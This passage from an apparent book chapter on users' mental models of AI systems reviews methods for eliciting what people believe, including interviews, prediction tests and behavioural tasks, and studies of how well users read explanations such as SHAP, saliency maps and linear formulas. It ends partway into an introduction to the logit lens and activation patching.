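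Users who want to correct or configure a system, like the mail user who wants to stop a mistake from recurring, need to know how it responds to changes. Fok and Weld accept this and exclude debugging, auditing and system development from their argument.

### Which requirements each view covers

The four views serve different end-user requirements, so a designer may need more than one of them for the same system.

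| Where design begins | Requirements it suits best | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Users' known beliefs | Predicting the system and correcting its everyday mistakes | Faults that nobody suspects |
| What the system computes | Finding hidden faults, and contesting how it reached a decision | Users who cannot interpret the findings |
| Beliefs inferred for each user | Predicting the system and understanding a surprising output | Systems that cannot describe themselves accurately |
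| The task | Knowing when to rely on an answer that can be checked, and justifying a decision | Predicting or correcting the system |

Contesting a decision may require two kinds of help. An applicant who thinks a lender's system used an unfair rule needs a faithful account of how it reached the refusal. If the applicant instead argues that they can afford the loan, evidence about their finances will be more useful. The help needed to justify a decision also varies. A doctor can defend one diagnosis by citing the evidence for and against it, but a hospital defending its use of a diagnostic system needs to know how the system performs across many patients.

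## How researchers find out what users believe

A design team that wants to start from users' beliefs, or to check a finished tool against them, has to put those beliefs into a form that other people can examine. Researchers call this elicitation. In some methods, people describe or draw what they think. In others, they answer test questions or make predictions or decisions, and the researcher infers their beliefs from the responses.

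In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) compare eleven methods for finding out what users believe. They would like a quick method with easily scored results, but the richest accounts tend to take the longest to collect and analyse.

### Describing, drawing and sorting

According to Mueller and colleagues, researchers usually interview users or ask them questions while they work. In a structured interview, the researcher asks every user the same prepared questions, transcribes the answers, and labels each passage with the kind of belief it expresses. Hoffman and colleagues suggest asking whether the user can imagine a situation in which the system would give a wrong answer. Interviews can reveal beliefs that nobody on the design team had thought of. However, the quality of an interview depends heavily on the interviewer's skill, and people leave out whatever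 seems too obvious to mention.

In 2025 Brachman and colleagues studied what users know, and what they want to know, about an agentic chatbot, which can take actions as well as answer questions. Sanchez and colleagues list the study among those that rely on interviews and open-ended written questions. It helps to separate what users know from what they want to know, because people only want to know about gaps they have noticed. A programmer who is sure that a coding agent cannot read the files listed in .gitignore will not ask whether it can. A list of users' questions therefore shows where they feel uncertain, but a designer needs another method to find out where they are confidently wrong.

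When people think aloud, they say what they are thinking as they work on a task. Norman's calculator users did this, and only their comments revealed why they kept pressing CLEAR. Researchers can also replay a recording after the task and ask people to explain what they did. This avoids interrupting them but relies on their memory. Both methods produce long transcripts that take time to analyse.

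In teach-back, the user explains the system to someone else. This exposes gaps that a list of facts can hide, because the user has to say how one step leads to the next. Hoffman and colleagues describe two shorter exercises based on criticising an explanation. In one, the researcher plants mistakes in an explanation and asks people to find them. In the other, called ShadowBox Lite, people read an explanation, such as one about a car's cruise control, list its strengths and weaknesses, and compare their list with an expert's. These exercises are easier than explaining a system from scratch, but they give people ideas and vocabulary that they might not have had.

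Diagrams suit people who find it easier to draw how parts fit together than to describe it. The user draws the parts of a system and labels the connections, and the researcher turns the drawing into a set of statements and compares them with an expert's. Hoffman and colleagues count ten concepts, seven relations and six complete statements in an expert's account of cruise control, including that a magnet is mounted on the drive shaft. A driver whose diagram contained four of the concepts and two of the statements would score 40% for concepts and 33% for statements. But the score measures agreement with the expert, and much of what the expert knows may be useless to a driver, who might know exactly when cruise control is unsafe without having heard of the magnet.

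Freer drawings can show what people imagine beyond the device in front of them. Sanchez and colleagues cite a study in which people drew the surroundings of conversational agents such as Amazon's Alexa. They also cite another study on how drivers categorise driver-assistance functions, a question that suits card sorting. In a card sort, people group cards that name parts or functions of a system, and the researcher looks at which cards they put together. The groups show which ideas people associate but reveal little about how they think one thing affects another. A mail user might put "folder size" beside "words" because they know that the sorter weighs both, or because they think bigger folders contain more words.

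### Six weeks outside the manager's door

Interviews are more informative when people have used the system in their own work and the researcher talks to them more than once. Tullio, Dey and colleagues (2007), in *How it Works*, took this approach in a university's human resources department. They built a system that estimated whether a manager could be interrupted and showed the estimate on a screen outside the manager's office, on a scale from red (do not disturb) to green.

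For three months, the system prompted each manager once an hour to say how interruptible they were, while it recorded sounds and activity on their computers. It then learned patterns that linked these recordings to the managers' answers. Its estimates were right 94% to 98% of the time on the training data. Tullio and colleagues switched off further learning before they installed the screens, so that the system would stay the same while they studied what people thought of it.

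Eight members of staff who reported to these managers took part in five interviews each. The first took place before the screens went up, and the rest followed at intervals of about a week. None of the eight knew anything about machine learning, and Tullio and colleagues worried that they would have no opinion about how the system worked. They therefore divided the question into four parts:

1. What can the system sense?
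2. Which of these things matter most?
3. How does it combine them into an estimate?
4. How does this fit with what you have seen it do?

Staff could also fill in a short survey on the screen before they went into the office. The interviewers used these answers to remind staff of particular visits.

By the end, people named fewer things that the system might be sensing. The average number they got right hardly changed, from 2.1 in the first week to 2.0 in the last, so a larger share of their list was correct. Their reasons for ruling things out were not always good. One person correctly ruled out cameras because they seemed "too Big Brother". Another wrongly ruled out sound because the display had not changed after she talked with her manager in the office.

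Beliefs about how the system reached its estimates were much more stable. Two people thought it followed a short list of rules, such as turning red if the manager was on the phone. Two thought it recognised what the manager was doing and looked up how important that activity was. Three thought it compared the current level of activity with a past average, which was closest to the truth. The eighth believed throughout that the manager was setting the colour by hand. When the interviewer asked why the screen would show red while the manager was free, this person suggested the manager had finished her work and forgotten to press the key.

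Half of the screens also showed up to three of the signals that had contributed most to the current estimate, such as "talking detected". This feature attribution made no clear difference to what people believed. Except for sound, when people learned about a signal from the screen one week, they almost always left it out of their explanation the next. The person who believed that the manager chose the colour manually saw these signals too, and thought they were the manager's justification for her choice.

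Interviews can uncover beliefs that designers would not think to ask about. A quiz about sensors would not have included the option that the manager was operating the display, because no designer would have thought of it. But with eight people from one department, the study cannot show how common any of these beliefs are. The researchers also had little chance to observe people acting on their beliefs, because staff often glanced at the screens in passing. People completed 43 surveys at the doors, and in only nine did they report relying on the display when deciding whether to interrupt.

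### Questions with right answers

A researcher who already knows how a system works can test people on it. Kulesza and colleagues did this with AuPair, the internet radio station. They asked six questions, each of which described a goal, such as getting the station to play more artists like the Beatles, and offered four actions. People chose the action they thought would work best. They also said how many of the options they had been able to rule out, which gave the answer a weight from 1 (little confidence) to 4 (complete confidence). A right answer counted as +1 and a wrong one as −1, and each was multiplied by its weight:

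comprehension score = sum over the six questions of (correctness × confidence)

The score ranges from −24, for someone who is certain and wrong every time, to +24, for someone who is certain and right every time. Two users with the same number of right answers can have very different scores, as in this invented example.

| | Four right answers | Two wrong answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| User A | Confidence 4 on each | Confidence 1 on each | (4 × 4) − (2 × 1) = 14 |
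| User B | Confidence 1 on each | Confidence 4 on each | (4 × 1) − (2 × 4) = −4 |

Someone who guessed at every question with a confidence of 1 would get one in four right and score −3 on average. User B scores slightly below this, despite getting four out of six right. Such a low score is arguably fair, since user B is sure of two false beliefs and will probably act on them. But the formula also gives low scores to modest people. A user who got all six right with a confidence of 1 would score only 6, less than half of user A's score.

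A difference between two groups could therefore come from their confidence instead of their knowledge. Kulesza and colleagues checked this by comparing their groups again without the weights, and the results were nearly identical.

Another limitation is that the questions don't distinguish between two kinds of mental model, knowing what to do and knowing why it works. A listener may know that a specific term such as "Merseybeat" steers the station better than a broad one such as "oldies", either because they understand how the station compares artists or because they tried both. They would choose the same action in either case, so the researcher has to ask a further question to find out whether they know why.

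Schrills and Franke (2020), in *How to Answer Why*, propose a test that would record users' beliefs directly. Participants would see descriptions of patients and the diagnoses made by a mock medical AI whose rules the researchers had written. They would then choose from lists to assemble the rules they thought the AI followed. One rule might be that diabetes is more likely if the patient is tired and has blood glucose above a certain level. The researchers would count the correct parts, the missing parts and the correct connections between parts.

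The result would show how many beliefs were wrong and which ones. Schrills and Franke had not yet tried the method when they described it. The lists would also remind people of factors they might not have thought of. Nobody could mark the answers for a large neural network whose rules are unknown. For such a network, Schrills and Franke suggest comparing people's rules before and after an explanation. This shows what the explanation changed, even if the researcher can't tell whether the change was an improvement.

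### Predicting what the system will do

In a prediction test, people see new cases and predict the system's output, or whether it will be right. The researcher then runs the system on those cases and compares the results with the predictions. This works even if nobody understands the system's internals, because its behaviour determines which predictions were correct.

The score depends heavily on which cases the researcher chooses. The mail sorter has a bigger hockey folder, so it puts a message in the baseball folder only when the words favour baseball by more than 3 to 1. Suppose two users take a test with 20 messages. One thinks that only words matter, and the other thinks that the sorter puts everything in the bigger folder.

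| | Words favour hockey (12 messages) | Words favour baseball by less than 3 to 1 (4 messages) | Words favour baseball by more than 3 to 1 (4 messages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sorter | Hockey | Hockey | Baseball |
| User who thinks only words matter | Hockey | Baseball | Baseball |
| User who thinks only folders matter | Hockey | Hockey | Hockey |

Both users get 16 of the 20 right, though each has overlooked what the other relies on. If the test had left out the middle group of messages, the first user would have had a perfect score. This is why Schrills and Franke argue that the number of correct predictions is not enough to evaluate an explanation. A researcher can learn more from the pattern of errors if the test includes cases where the suspected beliefs lead to different predictions. Hoffman and colleagues recommend asking people how confident they are in each prediction and why they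 made it, though someone then has to analyse the reasons.

Researchers can also ask people to estimate how often a system will be right. *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Kelly and colleagues in which participants predicted how accurately an AI agent would answer rounds of 12 trivia questions and earned more for closer estimates. This method takes little time and shows whether someone expects too much of a system. But it does not show where they think the system's error boundary lies, since two people who both expect nine right answers out of twelve may disagree about which nine.

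In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan measured how people draw that boundary for themselves. People learned whether a language model had answered one question correctly, and the researchers recorded how this changed their expectations about another question. They collected about 19,000 examples across 79 tasks from two standard sets of test questions for language models. Software could predict how people would generalise, which means people generalised in consistent ways. A design team could therefore estimate what users will conclude from a system's answers before releasing it.

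This method measures how a belief changes in response to evidence, whereas most of the other methods record what someone believes at one moment. Vafa and colleagues could also compare people's expectations with what the models got right. They found that more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people chose to give them, especially when mistakes had serious consequences. The records do not show why someone thought success on one question made success on another more likely, so a designer who wanted to change that inference would have to ask people about their reasoning.

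### Inferring beliefs from what people do

People sometimes say one thing and do another, so some researchers study users' decisions. One way is to log how people use a product. Kulesza and colleagues, for example, logged every adjustment users made to AuPair. Logs capture ordinary use with little effort, but the same action can have several causes. A listener who stops correcting an AuPair station may be satisfied with it or may have given up.

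Researchers get clearer evidence from a task in which the best decision depends on what people believe about the system. Han and colleagues describe experiments by Bansal and others in which an AI recommended whether to treat an object as defective. Participants accepted or overrode each recommendation, and mistakes carried a steep penalty, so they did better if they knew when the AI was likely to be wrong.

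Translation is harder to study in this way, because a translation can be flawed and still good enough for its purpose. Han and colleagues therefore gave the translations a specific purpose, which was to let a separate AI system answer a multiple-choice question about each passage. The 45 participants saw the question, heard the short French passage sentence by sentence, and read a machine's English translation. Before the system answered, they could replace any sentence of the translation with a professional one, at a price. The system used only the English text, so participants could not rely on their general knowledge to answer the question.

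A right answer earned 12 points, minus a share for each sentence the participant replaced. Participants lost six points if they failed to replace a sentence containing a translation mistake that led to a wrong answer. The possible results for a four-sentence passage with one such mistake were as follows.

| Sentences replaced | Points | Points short of the best result |
|---|---|---|
| Only the faulty one | 9 | 0 |
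| The faulty one and one other | 6 | 3 |
| All four | 0 | 9 |
| None, or only sound ones | −6 | 15 |

Han and colleagues call the last column simple regret. If it falls from one passage to the next, people are getting better at picking out the harmful mistakes without paying for replacements they don't need.

Over 16 passages, average regret fell for people who spoke fluent or intermediate French but rose for those with only basic French, who tended to replace more and more sentences to avoid the penalty. People learned most readily from translations that were incomplete or sounded unnatural, and from passages where the system had confused similar sounds. They learned least from the topic, although the system translated passages about sport worse than passages about science. When the researchers asked afterwards what people had looked for, the most common answer was unnaturally literal wording,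 which was consistent with their behaviour.

The experiment also shows why the choice of measure matters. One group of 15 people saw likely errors highlighted in the translation, another saw a transcript of the French, and a third had no help.

| | Questions answered correctly | Average total score |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 65% | 46.9 |
| Transcript | 68% | 49.8 |
| Highlighted errors | 70% | 38.5 |

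Highlighting led to more right answers than any other form of help. But people often replaced any highlighted sentence, whether or not it affected the answer, to their disadvantage. Han and colleagues conclude that highlights improved the results without teaching people much about the system. However, the groups were small and differed in their command of French. Among fluent speakers, the five people without help scored 71 on average, and the five with a transcript scored 54.

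Decisions reveal beliefs less precisely than they seem to. Suppose a participant is sure about three of the four sentences and thinks there is a probability p that the fourth contains a harmful mistake. Replacing it guarantees 9 points. Leaving it alone gives 12 points if it is sound and −6 if it is not, so the expected result is

12(1 − p) − 6p = 12 − 18p

This is less than 9 whenever p is greater than 1/6. Someone who thinks the sentence has a one-in-five chance of being wrong should replace it, and so should someone who is certain it is wrong. Their decision shows only whether they think the chance is above or below 1/6. A cautious person may even replace a sentence they consider almost certainly sound, because they dislike losing points. The participants with basic French may have had worse mental models of the translator, or may just have been more careful because they knew how little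 French they understood.

### Whether the methods measure the same thing

Hoffman and colleagues conclude from the evidence that different methods can lead to the same picture of a person's mental model, but they also cite cases in which the results differed. In a 2002 study by St-Cyr and Burns, people who drew better diagrams of a system were no better at predicting what it would do. In a 1984 study by Berry and Broadbent, people learned to control a simulated industrial process well while their understanding of it remained limited or even wrong.

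These results make sense if the methods measure different kinds of knowledge. A diagram mostly records a structural mental model, while a person can master a control task with a functional one. Someone may have learned from practice that a certain adjustment works without being able to say why, just as many people can ride a bicycle but cannot explain how they stay upright. Researchers would be wrong to treat only one of the two results as the person's real mental model.

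Researchers do not always choose deliberately between these kinds of knowledge. In *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy (2026) reviewed 88 studies that elicited people's mental models of AI systems and found that the choice of method depended more on the type of system and the habits of each research community than on any theory of what a mental model is. This was especially true in research on predictive and explainable AI and on self-driving and driver-assistance vehicles. If researchers who study cars use one method and researchers who study classifiers use another, a difference between their findings may come from the methods rather than the systems.

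The review also found that some studies evaluate what people understand about a particular system, while others explore what people think about a whole class of systems, such as voice assistants. A team that wants to fix a product needs a study of that product. Studies of a whole class are useful earlier, because they show what people will expect of a new product before they try it.

Functional and structural beliefs did not cover everything that the studies had elicited. Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy add analogical framings, in which people understand an AI system by comparing it with something familiar, and anthropomorphic ones, in which they understand it as they would a person. The programmer's mistake about the coding agent could take any of these forms:

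- Functional: "It doesn't read the files listed in .gitignore."
- Structural: "It gets its list of files from Git, which leaves those out."
- Analogical: "It works like Git, so it ignores the same files."
- Anthropomorphic: "It knows better than to look at my passwords."

A prediction test would catch the error in every case, since all four programmers expect the agent to leave the files alone. Only a conversation would show how their reasons differ. A designer would want to know this because a note that the agent does not get its file list from Git would correct the second programmer, but the fourth might still trust the agent's discretion.

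Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy offer nine guidelines meant to help researchers choose methods more deliberately and make studies easier to compare. Whether results from different methods can be meaningfully compared is still on Sanchez and colleagues' list of open questions. Hoffman and colleagues advise using more than one method in each study, so that researchers can at least see when the methods disagree.

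### Feeling that one understands

The simplest method is to ask people how well they understand a system, but their answers are a poor guide to what they know. In the AuPair study, people who had received only the basic tutorial rated their understanding at 4.5 out of 7 on the first day. After five days of using the station, their rating was 5.25, about the same as that of people who had learned how it worked. Their comprehension scores had not changed significantly and were still lower than the other group's. Kulesza and colleagues conclude that these users had convinced themselves that their mistaken beliefs were right.

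The same problem affects questionnaires about explanations. Hoffman and colleagues' questionnaire asks users, among other things, whether they understand an explanation, whether it seems complete, and whether it helps them judge when to trust the system. They tested it on eight volunteers, using explanations from experts and deliberately bad ones they wrote themselves. The experts' explanations scored 43 on average and the bad ones 30, though with so few people the difference was only marginally significant. The bad explanations were sparse and full of irrelevant details, as well as partly incorrect, so the test does not show whether people would notice a false explanation that was detailed and well written. Hoffman and colleagues treat satisfaction as a separate measure from understanding.

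Asking users how well they think they understand a tool is still useful alongside a test, because researchers can then identify users who are wrong but confident. These users most need to be given an explanation without requesting it, since they will not look something up or ask a colleague, as an unsure user might.

### Beliefs that change, and questions that change them

A single session shows only what someone believes that day. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* distinguishes the beliefs people bring to an AI system, which come mostly from prior assumptions, from those they form after using it. Holstein and Satzger say that research has largely neglected how mental models develop with continued use. The studies that followed people over time don't establish a general rule for how fast mental models change. Han and colleagues' participants improved within 16 passages, while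 Tullio and colleagues' office workers kept much the same theory for weeks.

One likely reason is that people in the translation task got feedback after each question on what their decisions had earned, while an office worker who saw a red display and walked away never learned whether the manager would have welcomed the visit. The two studies also measured different things, since someone can learn to spot bad translations without changing their ideas about how the translator works.

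The system may also change. Tullio and colleagues kept theirs unchanged to avoid a "moving target". Sanchez and colleagues point out that current AI systems adapt and increasingly act across a user's files, applications and the web. An accurate belief about one version of a coding agent may be false of the next, so a team has to record which version people were using and repeat its study after major changes.

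Asking people what they believe can change their beliefs. Hoffman and colleagues review a large body of research in which people understood something better after explaining it, and realized how little they knew when they tried to explain a complex system. This is good for learners, but if a researcher asks users for an explanation before giving them a prediction test, explaining may already have changed the beliefs being tested.

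Questions can also lead people to form beliefs they did not have before. In their first interview, Tullio and colleagues asked staff how a system that predicts interruptibility might work, before any of them had seen one. Some may have made up a theory on the spot and then stuck to it. The researchers saw the stability of people's accounts as a sign that the interviews were reliable, since participants had to describe the whole system afresh each time. But people who remember last week's answer may repeat it to be consistent. Some participants avoided discussing the system with colleagues because they thought this would be cheating, which suggests that they saw the interviews as a kind of exam.

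Researchers can limit these effects by observing behaviour before asking about it, and by asking open questions before mentioning possible answers. They can also leave some users out of the interviews. Hoffman and colleagues note that only part of a study's sample, perhaps 10 to 12 people, needs to be interviewed. If those people later use the system differently from everyone else, the questions have probably influenced them.

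### From beliefs to requirements

After its interviews, a team has a set of statements from users, some true, some false and many irrelevant to what users do. To turn them into a design, the team has to compare each one with how the system works, work out what mistakes it would lead users to make, and decide what users need to be able to do instead.

Schrills and Franke distinguish three ways a mental model can differ from the system. It can lack something relevant, include something irrelevant, or connect the right things in the wrong way. Tullio and colleagues' interviews produced an example of each, and a team could use these examples to improve the door display.

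| What someone believed | How it differs from the system | What could go wrong | What the user needs to be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system doesn't use sound | Something relevant is missing | They cannot tell why the display turns red during a conversation | Predict how talking affects the display |
| The system checks the manager's calendar | It uses no schedule | They take a green display to mean that no meeting is due | Know when to check the calendar themselves |
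| The manager sets the colour | The colour is an estimate from sensors | They treat a wrong estimate as the manager's wish | Know when to overrule the display |

The right-hand column lists what the user must be able to do, but not how the team should make that possible. The team could meet the last requirement by labelling the colour "automatic estimate", training staff, or letting managers set the colour, which would make the belief true.

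Some complaints describe real faults in the system rather than misconceptions. Staff often told the interviewers that the display showed a manager as available when the office was empty. They were right, because the system could not detect whether anyone was there. An explanation would help staff allow for this fault, but a sensor that detected the manager's presence would remove it. Users were sometimes right in Hong and colleagues' interviews too, so the team should check a surprising belief against the system's actual behaviour before calling it a misconception.

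A false belief that affects no decision can stay off the list. Norman's calculator users, for example, lost almost nothing by pressing CLEAR too often. The programmer's belief about .gitignore belongs near the top even if few people hold it, because one mistake could expose a company's passwords.

Interviews are a poor way to find out how many people hold a belief, and they can miss it altogether. If one user in ten has a particular misconception, the chance that ten randomly chosen interviewees all lack it is

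0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

A round of ten interviews would miss a misconception held by one user in ten about a third of the time, and one held by three users in ten only about 3% of the time. Interviews with a dozen people are a reasonable way to discover common mistakes, but the team needs a larger survey or test to learn how common each one is, and a separate search for rare mistakes that would do serious harm.

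For that larger test, the team can rewrite each belief as a prediction that only someone who held it would make. Someone who thinks the manager controls the display will expect it to stay green when she starts a phone call without touching anything, while someone who knows the system listens for talking will expect it to move towards red. Asking a few hundred people one question about this case would show how many hold the belief, and the team could ask a new group the same question after changing the display.

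## Whether users can make use of displays of model internals

A user may study a display of how a mail sorter works and still predict the wrong folder for a message. The display may have left out the folder sizes, which is a fault in its content, or made them hard to find among hundreds of word weights, which is a fault in its presentation. Or the user may not know what a weight is, in which case a short lesson might be enough.

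Each cause has a different remedy. If the content is at fault, the designer has to choose other facts to display, and users' beliefs are one guide to choosing them. If the presentation is at fault, repeated testing may be enough. If users only lack training, the display can stay as it is. Most experiments on displays of model internals were not designed to separate these causes, but their details often suggest which one was responsible.

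### Data scientists and feature scores

Data scientists should be among the people best prepared to read such displays. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested them on two popular tools. One was SHAP, applied to a model made of many decision trees. The other displayed a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate score for each feature, so a graph can show exactly what each feature contributes. Both models used 1994 American census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and both were right about 90% of the time.

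The researchers planted faults in the data. For example, they changed the age of one in ten high earners to 38, which made the predictions jump at that age. Then they watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company explore the data with one of the tools. Only four noticed anything wrong with the age data, although the researchers had asked how age was related to income. One participant did not know why 38 had so much influence but decided it made sense because the graph clearly showed it. On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems in the exercise, yet they rated their understanding of the displays at 5.6 out of 7.

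Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience, asking them what the axes of each graph represented. The table shows how well they described the axis showing the scores.

| What the graph explained | Accurate | Partly accurate | Repeated the axis title | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prediction | 5.6% | 16.4% | 23.4% | 54.6% |
| One feature | 1.9% | 7.5% | 43% | 47.6% |
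| The whole system | 1.9% | 1.9% | 48.2% | 48% |

Many of those who were wrong thought the scores were the system's predictions. Describing an axis is a demanding test, because a person can see which bar is longest without being able to define its units. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that they found it hard to tell a general grasp of the graphs from a deeper understanding of the scores.

About half of the people in the survey saw scrambled explanations, in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to matter most. People rated these explanations about as reasonable as the real ones. They did have less confidence in the system behind them, so they were paying some attention to the content. But few people in either group expressed any suspicion, and scrambling did not significantly affect whether they thought the system was ready for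 use. Overall, about two-thirds thought it was.

Lack of instruction cannot be the whole cause, because everyone had access to a tutorial that explained the scores. People who had worked with machine learning for longer read the graphs more accurately and were less willing to put the system into use. Presentation probably also mattered, since people read the additive model's graphs more accurately and with less effort than SHAP's, though the two tools explained different systems. Some participants trusted SHAP simply because it was popular.

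The most common mistake was to take scores for predictions, which is a mistaken belief about the tool rather than the system it explained. A designer who knew this could state on the graph that the scores are not predictions. This would be a modest case of designing from users' beliefs, without changing what the tool computes.

### A formula in plain view

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), whose results surprised Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, used a model simple enough to show in full. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression, a formula that adds up weighted features. Some people saw the formula and others saw only its predictions. In most of the experiments, the formula used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight.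 Everyone saw the same predictions for typical apartments, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the display.

People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting its output. Those who saw the eight-feature formula were the worst, even compared with people who saw no formula. Seeing the short formula did not make people follow the system more closely, although on typical apartments they would have done better, on average, by copying its predictions.

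An obvious weakness of the formula was that it added $350,000 for each bathroom, however many bedrooms there were. It therefore valued a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms at $700,000 more than one of the same size with a single bathroom. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this inflated price less than people who could not.

The fact people needed was on the screen, so the content did not cause the problem. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. In the third experiment, people estimated the price of every apartment before they learned about the system, and those who saw the formula no longer did worse. In the fourth, some people saw a red message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Seeing the formula again made people worse at correcting the price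 when there was no message. People who saw the message corrected the price more, and the formula made no significant difference to them. The change in presentation solved the problem without a lesson or new facts about the system.

The people who could not see the formula misunderstood it. They predicted that the system would give the odd apartment a lower price than it did, apparently because they assumed it would discount the extra bathrooms as they would. Yet they estimated the actual price better than the people who knew what the formula did. The participants were laypeople using one simple system, and experts or users of more complex systems might respond differently.

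### Learning to predict a system from examples

Many explanations reveal the output they explain, so a test that asks people to predict a model's output can be too easy if they see an explanation of the same case. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) designed two tests that avoid this problem. Their participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The tests used two neural networks, one that classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and one that predicted income from census records.

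In one test, students studied 16 examples, predicted the network's output for new cases, studied the same 16 examples again with explanations, and then predicted again. In the other, they saw a case with its output and predicted the new output after some words or values changed, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one. The networks were wrong on half of the cases, so students could not succeed by classifying the reviews themselves.

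Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation. LIME scored the most important features, and Anchor gave a rule that nearly guaranteed the output. The third kind showed a similar example from the training data, the fourth showed a series of small changes that would reverse the output, and the fifth combined the other four. Most students worked with one network and one kind of explanation, but ten took the tests again with the other network and a different kind. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to students' accuracy, which was between 63% and 71% beforehand. Its left and right halves divide the same responses in different ways.

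| Explanation | Film reviews | Census records | New cases | Altered cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Similar example | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Changes that reverse the output | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of these results are statistically significant: LIME on census records and similar examples on altered cases. With twenty comparisons, about one would be significant by chance even if no explanation helped. But the margins of error are around ten points in either direction, so the other explanations may also have helped. Students gave the combined explanation some of the highest ratings, though its effects were not significant, and Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people were more often right after an explanation they rated highly.

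One of the failures was clearly due to the content of the explanation. The network had classified a sentence about a "bittersweet" film as positive. In the altered version the film was "teary", other words had changed too, and the output became negative. Only 7 of 13 responses predicted this. Anchor's explanation was that the word "bittersweet" nearly guaranteed a positive output, which doesn't help students predict the output once the word is gone. Neither training nor a clearer layout could have supplied the missing information. To choose a better explanation, the designer would need to know what students were trying to do, but not what they believed about the network.

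Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, ran a similar test on a network that recognises objects in photographs. Sixty-four people with technical backgrounds predicted whether the network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. They could see 12 similar photographs and the network's results for them. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps for those examples, and they were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for the others. The difference is barely statistically significant, and it amounts to less than one extra correct prediction out of 14.

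People predicted that the network would be right 67% of the time, but it was right on only six of the 14 photographs (43%). They correctly predicted 79% of its successes but only 47% of its false alarms and 37% of the animals it missed.

The maps did affect what people noticed. When the researchers asked which features the network responded to, 84% of the features named by people with maps were things that a map can highlight, such as legs and ears. The figure was 55% among people without maps, who more often mentioned the background or the colours. Brightness and contrast can also affect a network, but a map cannot highlight them because they do not belong to particular pixels. When the network missed an animal, the map was nearly blank, because it marks only the evidence the network found.

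These limits come from what the maps contain, so they would remain however well people learned to read them. Alqaraawi and colleagues recommend adding information about the network as a whole, such as how much a visible nose affects its detection of cats. But participants' belief that the network would usually succeed may have contributed as much to their mistakes as the maps' limits did, and the study cannot separate the two causes.

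### Comparing a map with one's own explanation

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose that people predict a system's answer by first assuming it will be the same as their own. They then compare the saliency map with the areas they would have pointed to in defending each possible answer. The closer the match, the more likely they think that answer is.

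For a choice between two labels, A and B, the theory reduces to

P(A | map) ÷ P(B | map) = [P(A) ÷ P(B)] × e^(λ(s_A − s_B))

P(A) is the probability that a person gives to label A before seeing the map. s_A, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how closely the map matches the one people would draw to justify A. λ determines how strongly this similarity affects their belief, and the researchers chose the value that best fitted people's answers.

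For one photograph in the study, the choice was between "toaster" and "quill". Suppose, with invented numbers, that people favour "toaster" by 3 to 1 before they see the map. The map has a similarity of 0.8 to the areas they would mark for a quill and 0.3 to those they would mark for a toaster, and λ is 4. Seeing the map then multiplies the odds on "quill" by e^(4 × (0.8 − 0.3)), or about 7.4. This raises them from 1:3 to about 2.5:1, a probability of 71%.

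Yang and colleagues tested the theory on 89 photographs, 59 of which the network had misclassified. One group of people outlined the areas that mattered for the true label, and another group outlined those that mattered for the alternative. Another 41 people predicted the network's choice without a map, and their predictions gave the starting probabilities. A further 46 people made the prediction with a map.

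Without maps, people expected the network to choose the true label 73% of the time. The maps made their predictions about 14 percentage points more accurate when the network was wrong and about 3 points less accurate when it was right. The theory had predicted a gain of 12 points and a loss of 2. Across the photographs, the rank correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. Some of this agreement comes from the starting probabilities, which the researchers measured on the same photographs. But the full formula predicted people's answers significantly better than the starting probabilities alone.

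Each map explained the same photograph that people were making a prediction about, unlike in the two earlier studies. The experiment therefore shows how people read a map, but not whether they learn anything from it about the network that they can apply to new photographs.

The work by Yang and colleagues is some of the best evidence for taking users' beliefs into account. According to their theory, even a faithful map will mislead people if it looks like their own explanation for the wrong label. In the experiment, 33 of the 89 maps made predictions worse. A better colour scale would not prevent this, though practice with the network might. A designer could use people's drawings to find the misleading maps in advance and add a warning to them, but every image would need new drawings, and the theory has been tested only on photographs.

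### Watching a language model choose a word

A language model processes text in a series of layers and converts the last layer's activations into probabilities for the next word. The logit lens applies the same conversion to earlier layers to show which words the language model would predict if it stopped there. Activation patching uses two similar prompts with different answers. Given "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", the language model continues with "Paris", and given the same prompt about the Colosseum, it continues with "Rome". A researcher copies the activations from one point in the first run to the same point in the second. If the second run now produces "Paris", those activations carried the information that made the answers differ.

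*PatchLens* describes a tool that lets non-experts try both techniques in a web browser. The tool began with a workshop in which 13 philosophy graduate students used the logit lens in a programming notebook. One student gave the language model pairs such as "king: queen" and "actor: actress", followed by "pilot:". The middle layers ranked "steward" highly, but the model's final prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The student could not tell whether this revealed anything general about the model.

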